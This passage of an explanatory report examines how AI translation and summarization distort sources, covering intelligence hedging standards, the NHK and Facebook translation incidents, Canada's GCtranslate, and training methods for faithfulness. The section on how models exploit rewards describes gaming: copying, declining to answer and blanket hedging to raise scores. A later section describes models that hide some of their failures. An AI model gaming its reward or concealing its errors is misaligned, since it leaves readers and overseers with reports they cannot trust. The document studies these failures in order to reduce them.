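On July 26, 1945, the United States, Britain and China demanded that Japan surrender or face "prompt and utter destruction". Two days later, Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki told reporters that his government would *mokusatsu* the demand, a word that usually means to ignore something or treat it with silent contempt. The Allies took his statement as a rejection, and American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. From 1950 on, some writers argued that Suzuki had only meant to withhold comment, and that a better translation might have prevented the bombings.

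UT Permian Basin's *Hiroshima and Nagasaki the Translation Error That Supposedly Changed History* calls this story a myth, and most historians think the Allies understood the word correctly. Prewar editions of a standard Japanese–English dictionary defined it as "take no notice of, ignore" or "treat with silent contempt". According to Wikiwand's article on the word, the 1954 edition added "remain in a wise and masterly inactivity", and the 1974 edition removed it. The milder meaning was therefore added only after the controversy had begun. In the same statement, Suzuki also dismissed the declaration as unimportant and promised to continue the war, which left little doubt about what he meant by the word.

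It is also doubtful that another translation would have changed American plans. The order to use the bombs was dated July 25, before the Allies issued their demand. President Truman could still have withdrawn the order, but a reply of "no comment" would not have been the surrender he had asked for.

Japan's leaders were divided at the time and hoped that the Soviet Union would mediate, so Suzuki's statement may have sounded firmer than his government was. If so, "ignore" was a faithful translation of a statement that misrepresented Japan's intentions. Correcting that impression was a job for an intelligence analyst, who could have reported the statement accurately and separately assessed how far to believe it. A translator couldn't have corrected it by choosing a softer word.

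### Likelihood, confidence and source

Intelligence analysts try to report separately how likely an event is, how confident they are in that judgment, and who supplied the information. Likelihood and confidence are easy to confuse. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. The same analyst might give a candidate an even chance of winning an election in a country without opinion polls, but with low confidence, because one good poll could change the estimate completely. A decision maker might act on the first kind of estimate but ask for more information before acting on the second.

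Ordinary words convey likelihood poorly. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled a 1951 report that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65–35 in favor, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

The official American standard, *Intelligence Community Directive 203*, therefore assigns a range to each term.

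| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The embassy's "might" is not on this list. If a model replaces it with "is likely to", a reader trained on the directive will take the chance of a delay to be at least 55%. Even translating between two kinds of official English is risky, because British analysts use "realistic possibility" for a chance of 40 to 50%, a range that overlaps two of the American terms. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that LLMs are not reliable at this kind of matching.

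The directive also forbids analysts to state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. It requires them to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including a source's access, motives and possible bias. They must also distinguish the information they received from their own assumptions and judgments. A companion directive, 206, covers how to cite sources.

An analyst following these rules might turn the embassy report into this assessment:

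> If the talks fail, the ministry will probably postpone the vote. We have low confidence in this judgment. It rests on two officials who have not seen the minister's instructions, and the ministry denies it.

An obvious way for a model to shorten the assessment is to merge the sentences that the directive keeps separate.

| Short brief | What it merges | What the reader wrongly believes |
|---|---|---|
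| "Low confidence that the vote will slip if talks fail." | Likelihood and confidence | A delay is improbable. |
| "Officials: vote will probably slip if talks fail." | The officials' information and the analyst's judgment | The officials estimated the odds themselves. |
| "Two sources confirm likely delay if talks fail." | The number of sources and their quality | The evidence is solid. |

The error in the first brief is especially hard to spot because every word comes from the assessment or closely paraphrases it. But in everyday English, "I have low confidence that it will happen" means "I doubt it will happen", while the analyst thought a delay was more likely than not.

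People made such mistakes long before they used AI. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies wrote a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programs and released a shorter paper to the public. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two in 2004. The classified text had "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction programs", but the public paper omitted "We judge that", which presented an assessment as fact. It also left out an admission that the agencies had little specific information about Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile. The committee concluded that removing these caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public, who could not read the original. An AI tool that shortens estimates could make similar cuts in hundreds of briefs a day, without an editor deciding on any of them.

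### Two public embarrassments

Most diplomatic and intelligence documents are secret, so the best-known failures of machine translation in international affairs come from broadcasting and social media.

On February 10, 2025, the Japanese public broadcaster NHK streamed an English-language report about China's reaction to a Japan-US summit. The report mentioned the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims under the name Diaoyu. *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (The Japan News, 2025) reports that an employee noticed the phrases "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture" and "Japan controls the Diaoyu Islands" in the Chinese captions. NHK shut down the captions in all nine languages the same day.

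According to Jiji Press' *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025), NHK automatically generated English captions from the audio, and Google's software then translated them. Chinese texts mostly use the name Diaoyu, so a system trained on them would presumably favor it. The translation was fluent and referred to the right islands, so it was nearly perfect by the usual tests. But a government or national broadcaster also signals whose claim it accepts by the name it uses for the islands, and the captions made NHK appear to use China's name.

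NHK had shown notices that the translation was automatic and might be incomplete, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. But a warning that a translation may be incomplete gives viewers no reason to suspect that a name has been changed, and NHK still had to answer for the words on its screen. Its president, Nobuo Inaba, called the service inappropriate for NHK but also said that the broadcaster urgently needed an AI translation system of its own.

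NHK had particular reason to be sensitive. In August 2024, a Chinese staff member reading the news on its radio service had departed from the script to say that the islands belonged to China. He meant to replace his employer's position with his own, which was clearly dishonest. The caption software had no known purpose of that kind, so its error was much less blameworthy, but a Chinese viewer who knew only the captions could have drawn a similar conclusion about NHK's position.

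Facebook made a cruder error in January 2020, when the Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited Myanmar. The office of Myanmar's leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, published a statement in Burmese on Facebook, and Facebook's English translation repeatedly called Xi "Mr. Shithole". The Wire's *Facebook Says Technical Error Caused Vulgar Translation of Chinese Leader's Name* (2020), a Reuters report, gives the company's explanation that its system had no entry for Xi's name in Burmese and guessed. Similar Burmese words beginning with "xi" or "shi" produced the same result. Google's translation tool did not make this error. Facebook apologized, and China's foreign ministry declined to comment.

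Readers were unlikely to believe that Suu Kyi had insulted her guest, so the error was offensive but not very deceptive. An earlier mistranslation from Burmese was more dangerous. In 2018, when about 730,000 Rohingya had recently fled a military crackdown in Myanmar, Reuters found a Burmese post that called for killing Muslims. Facebook translated it as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." An analyst relying on the translation to monitor threats would have seen a slightly odd but harmless sentence and moved on. Facebook temporarily removed its Burmese translation feature after Reuters published its findings.

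Both companies used dedicated translation software, and a current LLM would be much less likely to mistranslate Xi's name. The choice between Senkaku and Diaoyu is harder to fix with a better model, because both names are correct Chinese and the right one depends on whose statement it is.

### Canada's translation tool

Canada is the best publicly documented case of a government using machine translation for much of its daily work. Its public servants work in English and French, and *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* (Reevely and Hemmadi, 2025) reported that many had begun pasting potentially sensitive documents into free online translators. The government responded with GCtranslate, which it trained on the 8-billion-word archive of its Translation Bureau. An early version started in one department in June 2025. By September, users included the federal police and the Privy Council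 Office, which supports the prime minister, according to *GCtranslate* (Government of Canada, 2025).

In June 2026 the Canadian government announced that it was extending GCtranslate to the whole federal public service. The rollout began on April 30 and will continue until March 2027. Staff had already translated more than 300 million words with the tool, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages* (2026). In the Canada School of Public Service's *The GCtranslate Prototype, by Public Services and Procurement Canada* (2026), Zepporah Toh, a senior director on the project, says that much of this text would never have gone to a professional translator. She also says that the team didn't have time to complete all of the government's usual approval steps, because it had to "move at the speed of AI and not the speed of government".

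The Government of Canada's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* makes GCtranslate the default AI tool for routine internal translation. It requires a professional to review high-impact texts, such as those for ministers or the public, and strongly recommends a review of everything else. Under the Translation Bureau's *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes*, staff should first consider what harm an error could do, such as damage to someone's reputation.

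This is a sensible way to ration translators' time, but it assumes staff can tell in advance which texts are important. An internal email about the embassy report might seem routine until someone copies a sentence from it into a minister's briefing. A professional who reviews the briefing without seeing the original email could polish the French and never learn that the English included the word "might".

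On November 3, MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reported many errors in the tool's first six months, apparently counting from the start of the wider rollout. The government had warned staff to expect some errors. Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026), a notice to the agency's employees, warns that the tool may produce inaccuracies and that careful review remains essential.

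The tool can make many errors and still have a low error rate. If it made one serious mistake in every 10,000 words, 300 million words would contain 30,000 of them. In its June announcement, the Government of Canada said that translators assess the quality of the tool's output, but it gave no error rate. Bilingual experts could produce a useful figure by marking a random sample of real translations and separately counting the errors that change the meaning.

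Unlike a doctor or a judge, an official who can't check a translation is often the one sending it. More than 90% of Canadian federal translations go from English into French, according to the employees' union quoted in The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026). An English-speaking official who translates a notice with AI may miss an error in the French version. French speakers then bear most of the consequences, and the union warns of a two-tier system.

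The Translation Bureau plans to shrink by 339 employees over five years, through retirements and resignations, because departments are ordering fewer translations. A government spokesperson told The Canadian Press that the number could change with demand and that the bureau would keep enough staff for high-quality work. Kelly Burke, the official languages commissioner, insists that a qualified professional has to be involved to avoid errors. Both could be right if translators move from routine texts to reviewing. But if machine translations look good enough that departments order fewer reviews, demand will fall even if the translations are inadequate.

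### Soldiers, spies and foreign ministries

GCtranslate is not for secret documents. Armies and intelligence services need to translate such documents, often from languages with little training text. They also have too few linguists. Rahimi (2026) notes in *The False Hope Of AI For Warzone Language Needs* that fewer than 500 people in the British armed forces had a professional command of a foreign language in 2016. In the United States, at least 80% of special operations forces are supposed to have a basic level in a foreign language, but only three of the army's eight active-duty special operations formations met this target as of 2023.

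Rahimi argues that AI won't solve the shortage of linguists because it invents content, carries biases, misses cultural nuances and handles rarer languages badly. Coalition warfare and intelligence work still need people, on this view, and both countries should train more of them. The results for Somali medical instructions support the point about rarer languages. But training a linguist takes years, and a patrol that meets a villager tomorrow may have to choose between software and gestures, so the shortage will also lead armies to use AI despite its faults. A mistranslated greeting matters less than a mistranslated warning, so a commander could reasonably allow the software for greetings and insist on a linguist for questions about who is armed.

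Foreign ministries and intelligence services have also begun to use AI for summaries. In 2024, the US State Department introduced StateChat, an internal chatbot that can translate and summarize documents for staff. In May of that year, Frank Bajak of the Associated Press reported that thousands of American intelligence analysts were using Osiris, a CIA tool that writes annotated summaries of public and commercially available information. Annotated summaries are much better than bare ones because they let analysts go back to the source. But an analyst who reads foreign newspapers this way may still miss a rise in hostility if the tool tones down anger as the news browsers did.

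Outsiders can't tell how often these tools distort their sources, because the agencies don't publish the documents, the summaries or the decisions that followed. The documented harms are fairly small: NHK lost a service, Facebook had to apologize, and Israeli police held a man for hours over a mistranslated greeting. People most fear that a government will misjudge a threat because an AI brief dropped a caveat, but there is no well-documented public case of this. The absence of cases is weak reassurance, since the evidence would be secret and officials would have little reason to release it. Still, without such a case, predictions of an AI-caused diplomatic crisis rest on analogy, mainly with experiments such as one in which summaries of financial filings changed an LLM's investment decisions.

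Governments have run a few trials on public documents. In early 2024, Australia's corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, had Amazon test whether an LLM could replace staff in summarizing submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Staff and the model Llama 2 70B each summarized five submissions. The instructions asked for specific things, such as every mention of the regulator, with page references and enough context to understand it. Assessors who did not know that AI had written some of the summaries gave the staff's work 81% of the available points and the model's 47%. They said the model's summaries missed nuance and emphasis and sometimes included incorrect or irrelevant information. Some thought using these summaries would create more work, because someone would have to check them against the submissions.

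Llama 2 was not a leading model even then, the team had little time to adapt it, and the test covered only five documents, so the scores are almost no guide to current systems. The Australian test was still a fairer comparison than the British asylum pilot, in which specialists removed the faulty summaries before caseworkers saw them. Each summary in Australia had a stated purpose, and the assessors judged the model and the staff by the same criteria. An intelligence service could run a similar test on its own secret reports, adding criteria for likelihood, confidence and sources, and publish the scores without revealing any of the reports' text.

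## Which training and design changes make renderings more faithful?

Developers can train the model to distort its sources less, and they can design the product so that readers catch more of the distortions that remain. Most published training experiments use small open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, because retraining them takes little compute. These experiments show which methods work, but not how much the methods would improve larger commercial systems, whose developers may already use some of them.

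### Training on good examples

The simplest method is *fine-tuning*, which continues a model's training on a small set of examples. The developer collects sources paired with good renderings and adjusts the model so that it gives those renderings a higher probability.

Fine-tuning a model on text written by experts can make it less faithful to its sources. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B turn accounts of hospital stays into discharge instructions. Clinicians who didn't know which system had written each text counted 29 unsupported or contradicted details. After the team fine-tuned the model on instructions written by clinicians, its text became more fluent, but the count rose to 57. Unsupported procedures went from 2 to 11 and unsupported medications from 1 to 8. This is probably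 because the clinicians knew things about their patients that were not in the accounts the model received, so a model trained to imitate them learns to add details that its source lacks.

Corrected versions of a model's own output avoid this problem, but they don't help much by themselves. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) fine-tuned a model on corrected translations from English into five languages, without including the faulty versions for comparison. This reduced the rate of fabricated translations from 0.127% to 0.078%. Nearly all of the gain was in Chinese, while German, Czech and Icelandic got slightly worse.

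Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, added that information word by word. Four small models summarized news articles and chat conversations, and GPT-4o marked every passage that didn't agree with the source. Training then made the words in clean summaries more likely and the marked words less likely, and ignored the rest of each faulty summary. In one version, *unlikelihood training*, each marked word adds a penalty of

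$$-\log(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to that word. If the model is about to write "will" for "might" with a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 2.3. At a probability of 0.1 it is only about 0.1, so the training pushes hardest where the model is most set on the error.

For Llama 3.1 8B on chat conversations, this raised the faithfulness score from 4.58 to 4.75 out of 5, compared with fine-tuning on clean summaries alone. GPT-4o both marked the training data and gave the scores, so some of the gain may just be closer agreement with GPT-4o. Scores from a separate checker also rose, from 0.90 to 0.92. The method with the highest score still made ordinary mistakes. In one chat, Pam is busy shopping, cooking and cleaning for a birthday and asks Robert to collect some balloons. In the summary, she also asks for help with the shopping, cooking and cleaning.

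### Training on pairs

*Preference training* shows the model two renderings of the same source, one better than the other. Suppose the better one, $y_w$, says that the ministry "might" postpone the vote, and the worse one, $y_l$, says that it "will". If $\pi$ is the probability from the model in training and $\pi_0$ the probability from the original model, the most common method, *direct preference optimization*, minimizes

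$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The quantity shrinks as the model's preference for the faithful version grows. Because these two sentences differ in a single word, training acts almost entirely on the choice between "might" and "will". If they also differed in length or style, the model could learn to prefer the style instead.

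*TrueBrief* made pairs of summaries for preference training by planting errors in good summaries. An LLM replaced names and other specifics with false ones and rewrote some sentences to include unsupported information. Training on these pairs raised the faithfulness score of a model with 0.5 billion parameters from 0.72 to 0.77. With 7 billion parameters, the score rose from 0.95 to 0.96, no higher than with fine-tuning on the good summaries. This method may therefore have little left to fix in larger models, at least among the errors the score measures.

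More planted errors did not always raise the small model's score. With swapped names alone, it scored 0.71, slightly below its starting score. Lightly rewritten sentences raised the score to 0.77, but replacing these with heavily rewritten ones lowered it to 0.71 again. When the bad version is obviously different from the good one, the model can tell them apart without learning anything about faithfulness.

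Huang and colleagues object that planted errors often don't resemble the ones models make. *TrueBrief*'s errors, for instance, don't include lost hedges or missing denials, so training on them doesn't specifically teach a model to keep a "might". Developers could plant those errors too. It would be wise to include both weakened and strengthened hedges, since a model trained only against overstatement could learn to understate.

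Seethakantha and colleagues built training pairs from real errors. A detector flagged unsupported details in the model's discharge instructions, the model revised them, and the original and revised versions became a pair. Training on these pairs reduced the number of errors clinicians found from 29 to 15, compared with 36 for GPT-5 without special training. The entire reduction was in unsupported additions, which fell from 21 to 7, while the number of details that contradicted the source stayed at 8. The detector matches medical terms in the summary with terms in the source, so it can flag a drug that the source never mentions, but it will probably miss a sentence that uses the right terms and gets the relationship between them wrong. The trained model seems to have inherited this weakness.

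*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) builds its preference pairs using several detectors rather than one. That should help if the detectors miss different errors, but much less if none of them checks for omissions.

### Training against fabricated translations

For translation, Tang and colleagues automated the whole process. They had ALMA-7B-R, a model that other researchers had already trained heavily for translation, translate between 2 and 10 million English news sentences into each language. A quality estimation model scored how closely each translation matched its source's meaning, and the team flagged the worst as fabricated. Native speakers confirmed severe errors in 97% of the flagged Chinese translations and 87% of the flagged German ones. For each flagged sentence, the model produced 40 new translations,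 a program picked the one closest to the source, and the team paired it with the flagged translation.

Training that combined these pairs with ordinary fine-tuning on the good versions cut the rate of fabricated translations from 0.127% to 0.005%, or from about 600 to 24 in half a million sentences. Both parts were necessary. With the preference comparison alone, the Russian output collapsed and the average rate rose to 3.6%. The combined training slightly lowered the average score for general quality, from 81.8 to 80.8, but mixing in pairs that differed in ordinary quality restored it to 81.6 without bringing the fabrications back. The fabrication rate also fell from 0.273% to 0.030% in French, Italian and Spanish, which the training had not included.

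The 96% reduction was in gross failures. In most of these, the model had got stuck repeating a phrase, which a reader would notice at once. When the researchers lowered the threshold to include milder errors, the reduction was about 75%, from 1.07% to 0.27%. A translation that turns "might" into "will" is so close to its source in meaning that it would probably not be counted as an error at either threshold.

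### Rewarding faithfulness directly

In *reinforcement learning*, the developer doesn't supply examples. The model writes several renderings of the same source, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Everything then depends on the score. A simple one for summaries is

$$R=S+aC-bL,$$

where $S$ is the summary's support score, $C$ its coverage score and $L$ its length in words. The weights $a$ and $b$ set how much coverage and brevity count. The table scores four summaries of the embassy report with $a=1$ and $b=0.01$, treating the report as four key points: the possible delay, the condition, the two officials and the denial.

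| Summary | $S$ | $C$ | $L$ | Reward | Reward without coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "According to two officials, the ministry might postpone the vote if the talks fail; the ministry denies this." | 1 | 1 | 18 | 1.82 | 0.82 |
| The same sentence with "will" for "might" | 0.75 | 0.75 | 18 | 1.32 | 0.57 |
| The same sentence without the denial | 1 | 0.75 | 14 | 1.61 | 0.86 |
| "Two officials say the ministry might postpone the vote." | 1 | 0.5 | 9 | 1.41 | 0.91 |

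With all three terms, the complete summary scores highest. Without the coverage term, the ranking of the three accurate summaries reverses, and the nine-word version that leaves out both the condition and the dispute comes first. Every claim in that version is supported, so a developer who looked only at the support score would think the summarizer was perfect.

A score that includes coverage can still reward omissions if the coverage weight, $a$, is too low. Leaving out the denial saves four words, which raises the score by 0.04, but the lost coverage lowers it by a quarter of $a$. The omission therefore raises the score overall whenever $a$ is below 0.16. If the reader is an ambassador on the way to meet the minister, the developer would also have to give the denial extra weight.

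### How models exploit the reward

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write long answers to questions from supplied passages, a task close to summarizing. The only reward was the share of sentences that a checker found supported. The table shows the results for a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters.

| Training | Reward | Text copied from the passages | Average length | Questions declined |
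|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 39% | 74 words | 6% |
| Support reward | 99% | 73% | 14 words | 0% |
| The same, with a penalty for moving far from the original model | 92% | 39% | 60 words | 15% |
| The same, with a penalty for copying | 92% | 12% | 37 words | 65% |

The reward rose every time, but the answers got worse. With the plain support reward, the share of answers containing the expected facts fell from 46% to 28%. Copying is the easiest way to score well, because copied sentences are almost always supported. Sentences this model wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as copied ones. When the researchers penalized copying, the model mostly stopped answering, or wrote sentences so empty that the question alone supported them.

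Their solution scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it, it adds something to the question, and the passages support it. Any other sentence ranks last, however good the rest of the answer is. Across four models and five collections of questions, this cut the error rate in the models' own sentences by 38% at the median and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. Two LLM judges compared whole answers and rated their overall quality about the same as before training.

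A rule against all copying goes too far for summaries written for decision makers. An ambassador or a judge often most needs an official's exact words, and copying "might postpone" from the source keeps the hedge. A better rule for diplomatic or legal summaries would allow marked quotations and count them toward the length limit.

If a detector penalizes only overstatement, a model can exploit the reward by adding "possibly" to every sentence, including those the source states as fact. Readers then can't tell which hedges were in the source and which the model added. A reward for preserving the source's level of certainty therefore has to penalize both overstatement and understatement.

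A developer might try to avoid these tricks by rewarding a summary when its readers reach the same decision as readers of the source, but this reward could still lead the model to omit important information. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in a model trained to summarize information about a user so that another model could predict what the user would do. When the reward was the probability given to the correct prediction, the summaries concentrated on the user's past activities, kept little from the other sources, and dropped subtler information. A summarizer trained on investment decisions might likewise keep the information that determines the decision and lose the caveats that should make an investor less confident.

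Models don't always game the rewards they are trained on. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) rewarded summaries for staying on topic, which a model could exploit by repeating topic words. Two of the researchers read 200 of the summaries and found no such pattern, possibly because the reward also penalized length. Reading a sample is an easy precaution, though readers mainly find the tricks they are looking for.

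### Training against political slant

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a reward by comparing models' responses to matching requests about opposing subjects, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. *Sentiment consistency* measures whether the two responses treat their subjects with similar framing and tone. *Helpfulness consistency* measures whether each response properly answers the request. The reward uses both measures because a model can do well on the first by hedging every political answer, or on the second by enthusiastically arguing whatever the user asks.

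During training, a judge placed each response on a scale from 1 to 5 between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, and the reward was highest at 3. The researchers multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score, so a perfectly balanced refusal with zero helpfulness earned nothing. Adding the two scores would have given it half the points. For other prompts, the reward depended only on helpfulness.

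Training on about 500 prompts of each kind raised the sentiment consistency of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 21% to 62%, and its helpfulness consistency from 52% to 95%. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best commercial model in the comparison, scored 47% and 88%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge in training and GPT-5.5 in the final test, so the gains are less likely to reflect only one judge's preferences.

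The experiment concerned the model's own political writing, and the same reward would be wrong for summaries. A faithful summary of a right-leaning editorial leans right, but this reward would pull it toward the middle, which news browsers already do too often. A reward for summaries could compare the model's summaries of two copies of an article, identical except that the parties are swapped. If the model keeps criticism of Republicans but softens the same criticism of Democrats, or the reverse, it is adding a slant. Training on such pairs would penalize this unequal treatment without penalizing a summary for conveying the article's opinion.

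### Matching words to the model's own confidence

Several teams have trained models to express doubt when they are unsure. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) introduced one such method, *Faithful Uncertainty Tuning*, in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*.

1. The model answers the same question ten times.
2. For each answer, a program estimates the model's confidence as the share of the other answers that don't contradict it.
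3. A table converts this share into a hedge. A share between 0.4 and 0.55 becomes "possible", one between 0.55 and 0.7 "likely", and one above 0.9 "certain".
4. Another model works the hedge into the answer.
5. The original model trains on the hedged answers.

If six or seven answers in ten name the same film director, for example, the model learns to write that this person "likely" directed the film. Eikema and colleagues score each claim as $1-|D-C|$, where $D$ is how decisive the answer sounds and $C$ is the model's confidence in it. When scores are averaged over all levels of confidence, 1 means a perfect match and 0.5 means that the wording reveals nothing about the model's confidence. One 13-billion-parameter model improved from 0.52 to 0.78 with this training, compared with 0.58 when it was simply asked to express uncertainty. The model's accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

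Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, used reinforcement learning instead. Their model attaches a number to each sentence and earns a reward when the number matches its confidence, again estimated from repeated answers. The model also predicts how well its numbers match. If $F_{\text{pred}}$ is that prediction and $F_{\text{gold}}$ the actual result, training gives extra weight to good answers in proportion to $1+Z$, where

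$$Z=1-(F_{\text{pred}}-F_{\text{gold}})^2.$$

A correct prediction doubles the weight, while predicting 0.9 and getting 0.5 multiplies it by 1.84. Another model then converts the numbers into ordinary hedges. The table shows scores averaged over ten sets of tasks, using a revised version of the earlier scale.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 0.67 |
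| Reinforcement learning without the extra weight | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning with the extra weight | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| The same, converted to words | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Even with special prompts, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, so more capable models evidently don't automatically produce well-matched wording. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, found that in 13 models the confidence behind a given hedge varied by type of task. A reader who learned how much confidence a model's "probably" conveyed in one type of task could not rely on that in another.

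None of this teaches a model to preserve a source's confidence, and it could make matters worse. Suppose a 2015 paper concludes that a drug "may" prevent strokes, and later trials show that it does. A model that has learned of those trials will be almost certain of the claim, so wording that matches its own confidence would be "prevents strokes". A faithful summary still has to say "may", because that is all the authors concluded. The opposite problem arises when a source states something flatly and the model doubts it. In both cases, the summary should convey how sure the author sounded, regardless of the model's own confidence.

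The model's own doubt belongs in a rendering when it is about whether the model has understood the source. A translator of the Turkish *ertelemiş* may be certain that the speaker lacks first-hand knowledge but unsure whether the speaker heard the news or inferred it. "The ministry possibly postponed the vote" mixes the translator's doubt with the speaker's. "The ministry reportedly postponed the vote", with a note that the verb could also mean "apparently", keeps the two doubts separate. Confidence training could help a model decide when such a note is necessary.

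To preserve a source's hedges, a model has to put another person's degree of certainty into words. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that models do this poorly even when they have the exact figures. The most direct training would probably use pairs that differ only in the strength of a hedge, and include both claims the model knows to be true and claims it knows to be false. Without both kinds, the model might learn to keep only the hedges it agrees with.

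### Changes to the product

A developer who can't retrain a model can still check its output before anyone reads it. Seethakantha and colleagues tried this with the discharge instructions, using a detector to flag details for the model to revise, several times if necessary. Errors fell from 29 to 22. When the model revised its work without a detector, there were 31 errors, so simply telling it to try again didn't help. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, replacing bad translations at the time of use would have left only 0.002% fabricated, slightly better than their trained model. This approach requires an extra check on every text and causes a delay whenever one fails.

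Another option is to limit how freely the model writes. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) separates writing sentences from choosing among them, and uses a factuality score to help select sentences that fit the length limit. This can filter out poorly supported sentences without any retraining. But a sentence that is faithful by itself can still mislead if the selection drops the sentence that qualified it.

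**Links to the source.** Linking each claim to its source passage lets readers check a doubtful point without searching the whole document. In the heart-failure experiment by Verma and colleagues, physicians with linked summaries were about as accurate as those with the record alone, though the study did not test the links separately. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, seeing relevant passages made people more careful but led them to reject some correct answers. Pham and colleagues also cite research on AI search engines in which answers with more precise citations tended to contain more copying, and people found them less useful.

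If following a link takes 30 seconds, checking 20 claims takes ten minutes, nearly half of the 23 minutes that AI summaries saved British asylum caseworkers. Few people will check everything, so a product could highlight the links for claims that contain numbers, names or hedges, or that a detector flags as doubtful. It should also display the sentences around the linked passage. A reader who follows a link from "the ministry might postpone the vote" would then see the denial, which has no link of its own because the summary omits it.

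**Notes on omissions.** A summary can end with a short list of what it leaves out, such as "Not included: the ministry's response; background on the talks." From those nine words, an ambassador knows what to look up. A general notice that some details are missing would be useless, because that is true of every summary. But a model that overlooked the ministry's response when summarizing may overlook it again when writing the note. It would be safer to have the model list the source's main points before it summarizes, then have a program report which of them the summary doesn't cover.

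**Alternative translations.** Where a phrase has two plausible meanings, the product can show both. If Google Translate had shown the Kansas trooper that its Spanish could mean "look for the car" as well as "search the car", he would have had a reason to rephrase. A product can find such phrases by generating several translations and looking for differences in meaning, much as Eikema and colleagues compare repeated answers. This fails if every translation makes the same choice. A model translating the French text of Resolution 242, for example, would probably add "the" every time. Too many alternatives would make a text hard to read, so a product should show only those that could change what the reader does.

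A qualified bilingual reviewer can catch errors that no program was built to find, provided they have the source as well as the translation. Human review is the slowest and most expensive measure, and it is still imperfect. In the Seattle study, even professional translations contained errors that could affect care. Review makes most sense when a mistake would be hard to undo or many people will read the text. For other texts, reviewers can read only what an error detector flags.

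There is little direct evidence for the notes and the alternative translations, but testing them would not be difficult. Researchers could give decision makers the same summaries with and without a note on omissions and count how often their decisions differ from those of people who read the source.

### Rewarding disclosure

Most of this training would be the same whether a developer regarded dropping a source's hedge as dishonest or as bad workmanship, since both views call for dropping fewer hedges. The two views differ on how to score the errors that remain. A reward for accuracy gives an error the same score whether the model flags it or conceals it. A developer who cares about honesty would want the model to score higher when it flags an uncertain verb or an omitted dispute.

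Developers can't assume that this behavior will develop by itself. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. Before training, the model admitted about two-thirds of its failures. The 20 trained versions were similarly good at the puzzles, solving between 34 and 49% of them, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26 to 90%. In another test, changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which should make no mathematical difference, made the admission rate vary from 19 to 85%.

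The same variation appeared with an unrelated phrase. When the model had learned to write "Thanks for the question" without a rule for when to use it, some versions ended up including it in 90% of responses and others never did. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the phrase belonged there, 19 of 20 versions followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. Feng and colleagues conclude that behavior varies when training leaves it loosely specified. They also reduced the variation in admissions by penalizing the model for drifting from its original behavior on failed puzzles, though the small models then solved fewer puzzles. Puzzles are very different from discharge instructions, but a company that tests its summarizer only for accuracy could easily release a version that no longer expresses uncertainty.

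Rewarding models only for results may also weaken the evidence that testers use to judge honesty. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that small models rewarded only for correct answers about a text produced reasoning less faithful to the text, even when the answers were right. Such reasoning would be less reliable evidence of whether a model had noticed a caveat.

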